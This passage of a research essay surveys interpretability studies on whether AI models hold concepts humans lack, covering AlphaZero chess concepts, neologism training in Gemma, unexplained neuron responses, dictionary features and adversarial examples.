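$$\min \|\mathbf{v}\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_t^{+} \ge \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_t^{-} \ \text{ for all } t \le T$$

Here *T* is the length of the continuation, and ‖**v**‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in **v**. Making this sum small pushes most of those numbers to zero. (A vector of zeros satisfies the printed inequalities, so a working version also needs some minimum difference between the two sides.)

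Suppose the preferred continuation gives the activation (1, 4, 2) and the worse one gives (1, 1, 2). They differ only along the direction (0, 1, 0), where the preferred continuation has a value of 4 and the other has a value of 1. Many directions fit a single comparison, so the researchers added worse continuations that branch off at later moves. For plans that work by avoiding something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality so that the preferred continuation had to have the lower value.

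They then applied two filters:

1. **Teachability:** They showed positions that illustrate the concept to another AI agent that didn't know it. They kept concepts that helped the agent improve faster on similar positions. A random direction would not help.
2. **Novelty:** They kept concepts that contained information found in the activations from AlphaZero's games but not in those from human games.

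To decide which layers to search, they used 17,184 positions to compare how many dimensions the activations from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games occupied. In the two layers they chose, the activations from AlphaZero's games occupied more dimensions. The positions themselves did not explain this difference, because AlphaZero's positions occupied fewer dimensions than the grandmasters' before entering the network.

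Finally, the researchers taught the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. In one example, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack a weakened king, and most players would capture with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board, which is slow but the only plan that keeps White's advantage. The researchers describe the concept roughly as moving pieces across the whole board, but warn that any label oversimplifies it.

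After studying AlphaZero's moves, the grandmasters appeared better at finding the moves it would choose, and their comments suggested that they understood its plans. These results are good evidence that a model can contain useful ideas that even the best players haven't fully learned. The study had only four participants, so we can conclude less about how easily other people could learn these ideas.

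It is less clear that the concepts themselves were new. Schut and colleagues say that many of them combine familiar chess concepts in ways that break with traditional principles. The novelty may lie partly in knowing when to apply an idea. Their novelty filter also compares games, so it could classify a plan as new when players understand it but never choose it.

We can't estimate from the study how many of AlphaZero's concepts are alien to humans, because the first filter removed any that another AI agent couldn't learn from examples. A concept that was very hard to teach would probably not have been shown to the grandmasters.

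### Training new words and asking what they mean

We can also learn about a concept by asking a language model to describe it. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught new words, or neologisms, to Gemma 3 4B, an open language model from Google.

The training data for each new word consisted of 700 questions with three sampled answers each, or 2,100 examples. Each prompt ended with a request such as "Give me a ~ answer", with the new word in place of the "~". The answer showed the property the word was meant to have as its meaning, such as flattery. Training made these answers more likely than the model's ordinary ones by changing only the vector that represents the new word.

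The researchers then asked Gemma what the word meant. They collected one-word synonyms, and also had another model condense Gemma's answers to 12 questions into a longer description. To check these explanations, they used a method they call plug-in evaluation, in which they replaced the new word in the prompt with an explanation and measured whether the answers changed in the same way.

The table gives the results on 100 new questions. A score of 0% means the answers were no different from the model's ordinary ones, and 100% means they showed the property as strongly as the training examples did.

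| Property | New word | Longer description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The longer descriptions usually worked nearly as well as the new words, although nobody had trained the model to describe those words. The frequent use of "like" was an exception. A model can therefore learn a word without explaining it accurately, so the plug-in evaluation is necessary.

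In an early experiment, Gemma gave a particularly strange synonym, "lack", for the word that meant one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" reduced Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median response of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

But "lack" is an unfamiliar word for a familiar concept, since people know what a short answer is. The same is true of nearly every new word in this study, because the researchers chose the properties. The closest thing to a machine concept was a word for answers that a stronger Gemini model gives a higher probability. People can define that property but would struggle to judge it by reading an answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when prompted with the new word, compared with 28% when given five examples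 instead.

We could try the same approach on an unnamed feature by training a word on texts that activate the feature and asking the model to explain the word. If the explanation passed the plug-in evaluation and predicted where the feature was active, the feature would then have a name.

### The unexplained part of a neuron's response

When much of a model's activity is unexplained, that can look like evidence of concepts that humans lack. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) studied neurons rather than dictionary features in a 12-layer language model with the same design as GPT-2 small. He placed different tokens in the same position in a text and recorded which 40 produced the strongest response from each neuron. He then used the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input to check how many of the 40 belonged together.

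About 11 of the 40 tokens formed a related group, and they accounted for 28% of the response. The other 29 tokens accounted for 72%. Across four models, this unexplained share ranged from 61% to 72%. Oskin tested several possible reasons:

- **Noise.** He measured the responses on two separate sets of texts. The order of the unexplained tokens was similar in both, with average correlations of 0.52 to 0.64, depending on the model. For 11% to 20% of neurons the correlation was below 0.2, so noise could be the explanation there.
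- **A mixture of several concepts.** None of the 1,444 neurons he examined had more than one distinct group among its unexplained tokens.
- **Dependence on context.** If a neuron responded to a token only in a particular relation to other words, its response should vary more between texts. On average, responses to the unexplained tokens varied slightly less than responses to the others.
- **Moving information between layers.** Neurons that contributed more to this routine work had slightly more nameable responses, not fewer.
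- **Weights that never trained.** The input weights of all 36,864 neurons changed substantially during the later part of training.

These checks suggest that most of the unexplained response is real, but they don't suggest that it represents a concept humans lack. The input vectors place words with similar meanings close together, but they can fail to group words that share a grammatical class or have related roles in a sentence. Oskin therefore sorted the tokens by how many layers back the signals driving the neuron came from. Many of the resulting groups were familiar from grammar, such as pronouns, prepositions and words that begin sentences.

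The groups are rough. One contained "can", "may", "could" and "should", but also "make" and "using". The method for tracing the signals worked only moderately well in the main model, where it ranked the unexplained tokens above other candidates with an AUROC of 0.58 (guessing would give 0.50). It reached 0.83 in a model with a different activation function. The grammatical groups also make the test for mixtures less convincing, because a test based on similarity between tokens would probably miss a neuron that mixes several grammatical classes.

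Oskin's result is still a reason to be cautious about unexplained shares, because they can depend on the measure of relatedness. Most of the response had no name under one measure, but much of it began to look familiar when he used another.

### Treating a concept as a set of inputs

Zhang, Lin and colleagues treat a concept as a set of inputs, so the inputs that activate a feature are a concept whether or not people have a word for it. Their feature for tigers and cars seems to mix two concepts only because we have separate words for tigers and cars.

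This definition makes it easy to call every feature a concept, even one that is active on a meaningless collection of texts. It is more useful to ask whether the inputs that activate a feature have something in common. Zhang and colleagues looked for sets of inputs that do, in 36 dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, using about 169,000 tokens.

First, they looked for hierarchies without using human labels. For each feature, they found the smallest other feature that was active on at least 70% of the same tokens. When this larger feature was active on under 1% of all tokens, 70% of the pairs consisted of a specific concept and a more general one. For example, features for Reuters and CNN fell within a feature for news media. But for 87% of features, the larger feature was active on at least 1% of all tokens, so this pattern applied to only a minority.

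They then examined the tokens that activated both of two features. A rule described 31% of these overlaps well, with an F1 above 0.7, but only 1% to 4% of the sets of tokens that activated one feature and not the other. For example, one feature responded to forms of "add" and another to verbs about sorting. Their overlap contained words for adding, inserting and deleting, a combination that neither feature's description would suggest. Other overlaps had no apparent meaning, even though the two features were often active together.

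Some concepts in the dictionaries differed slightly from human ones. For each letter, the researchers chose as the best match the smallest feature active on at least 70% of the tokens that start with that letter. The feature for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", so "b near the start" would describe it better. Only 5% of these features closely matched their letter.

These examples support the idea that models divide up the world differently from us. Still, people could describe "b near the start" and the overlap of editing words once they saw examples, so they could understand these concepts even though they had no ready-made names for them.

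### Do adversarial examples reveal non-human concepts?

Adversarial examples are inputs with small changes that cause a network to make a mistake. Freiesleben describes a photograph of a panda that a network classified as a gibbon after researchers added noise too faint for people to see. In another case, a small printed patch made networks classify nearby objects as toasters. If networks relied only on human concepts and used them as people do, such changes shouldn't have these effects.

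Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that networks learn patterns that people don't use but that reliably predict the right answer on new images. For example, a network might identify sweaters by their typical texture, while a person relies on their shape. Freiesleben draws on this work to conclude that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts, and speculates that useful non-human concepts outnumber useful human ones.

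In their position paper on new words, Hewitt and colleagues cite adversarial examples against the argument that larger models will eventually share our concepts. They expect such examples to persist, and think that machines with superhuman abilities will widen the gap between human and machine concepts.

There are several replies to the argument from adversarial examples:

- **People may be able to learn the patterns.** Someone who doesn't normally use texture to recognise a sweater could still learn to do so. According to Freiesleben, it remains an open question whether people can understand all of the patterns that networks use.
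- **The network may have familiar concepts but give them the wrong weight.** Freiesleben argues that the shape of a panda should override a texture that resembles a gibbon's. A network could represent both shape and texture and still rely too much on texture.
- **Some altered inputs are unlike anything in the training data.** A network's mistake on such an input may reveal little about the concepts it uses on ordinary ones. This reply works less well against Ilyas and colleagues, because the patterns they found also work on natural images.

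There is also evidence that networks use human concepts. Freiesleben cites a method called TCAV, which shifts a network's activations along the direction of a chosen concept and checks whether the predictions change. TCAV showed that one network relies on colours such as red and yellow to recognise fire engines. But like a probe, it can't show how many other concepts the network uses.

Adversarial examples are good evidence that networks either use different concepts from ours or use the same concepts differently. They are much weaker evidence that networks have concepts humans lack, because people may still be able to understand what caused a mistake.

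### What would show that a feature is alien?

We would first need evidence that the feature represents something the model uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give three conditions for this, based on work by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The activations must carry information about a property, and the model must use that information. These two conditions resemble Freiesleben's. The third is that inserting the information when an input lacks the property must make the model treat that input as having it.

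The first condition is hard to test for an alien concept because people can't label examples of it. Researchers could instead test whether a second model can learn from examples to predict when the feature will be active on new inputs. Success would suggest that the inputs that activate the feature share a real pattern. The feature should also reappear when researchers retrain the dictionary, and be absent from dictionaries trained on random networks.

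We would then need to show that people can't learn the pattern. Suppose that people and the second model take the odd-one-out test, where guessing would score 20%. The people take it again after long practice with feedback, using new texts. These invented results show how we might interpret different outcomes:

| Second model | People before practice | People after practice | Most likely interpretation |
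|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75% | 80% | People recognise the pattern but lack a good label |
| 80% | 20% | 65% | The concept is new to people, but they can learn it |
| 80% | 20% | 20% | The concept may be alien |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | There is no evidence of a shared pattern |

The people taking the test should include specialists in the subjects of the texts. They should also be allowed to use notes, long descriptions and the feature's effects on the model's output, because a concept they can understand with such help is not alien.

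Even the third result would not be conclusive. However many attempts to teach a feature fail, a better teacher or explanation might still succeed, which would show that the feature isn't alien. The strong principle of explanatory optimism is hard to refute for the same reason. Repeated failures would still be a serious problem for anyone trying to oversee the model, especially if switching off the features people failed to learn made it perform much worse.
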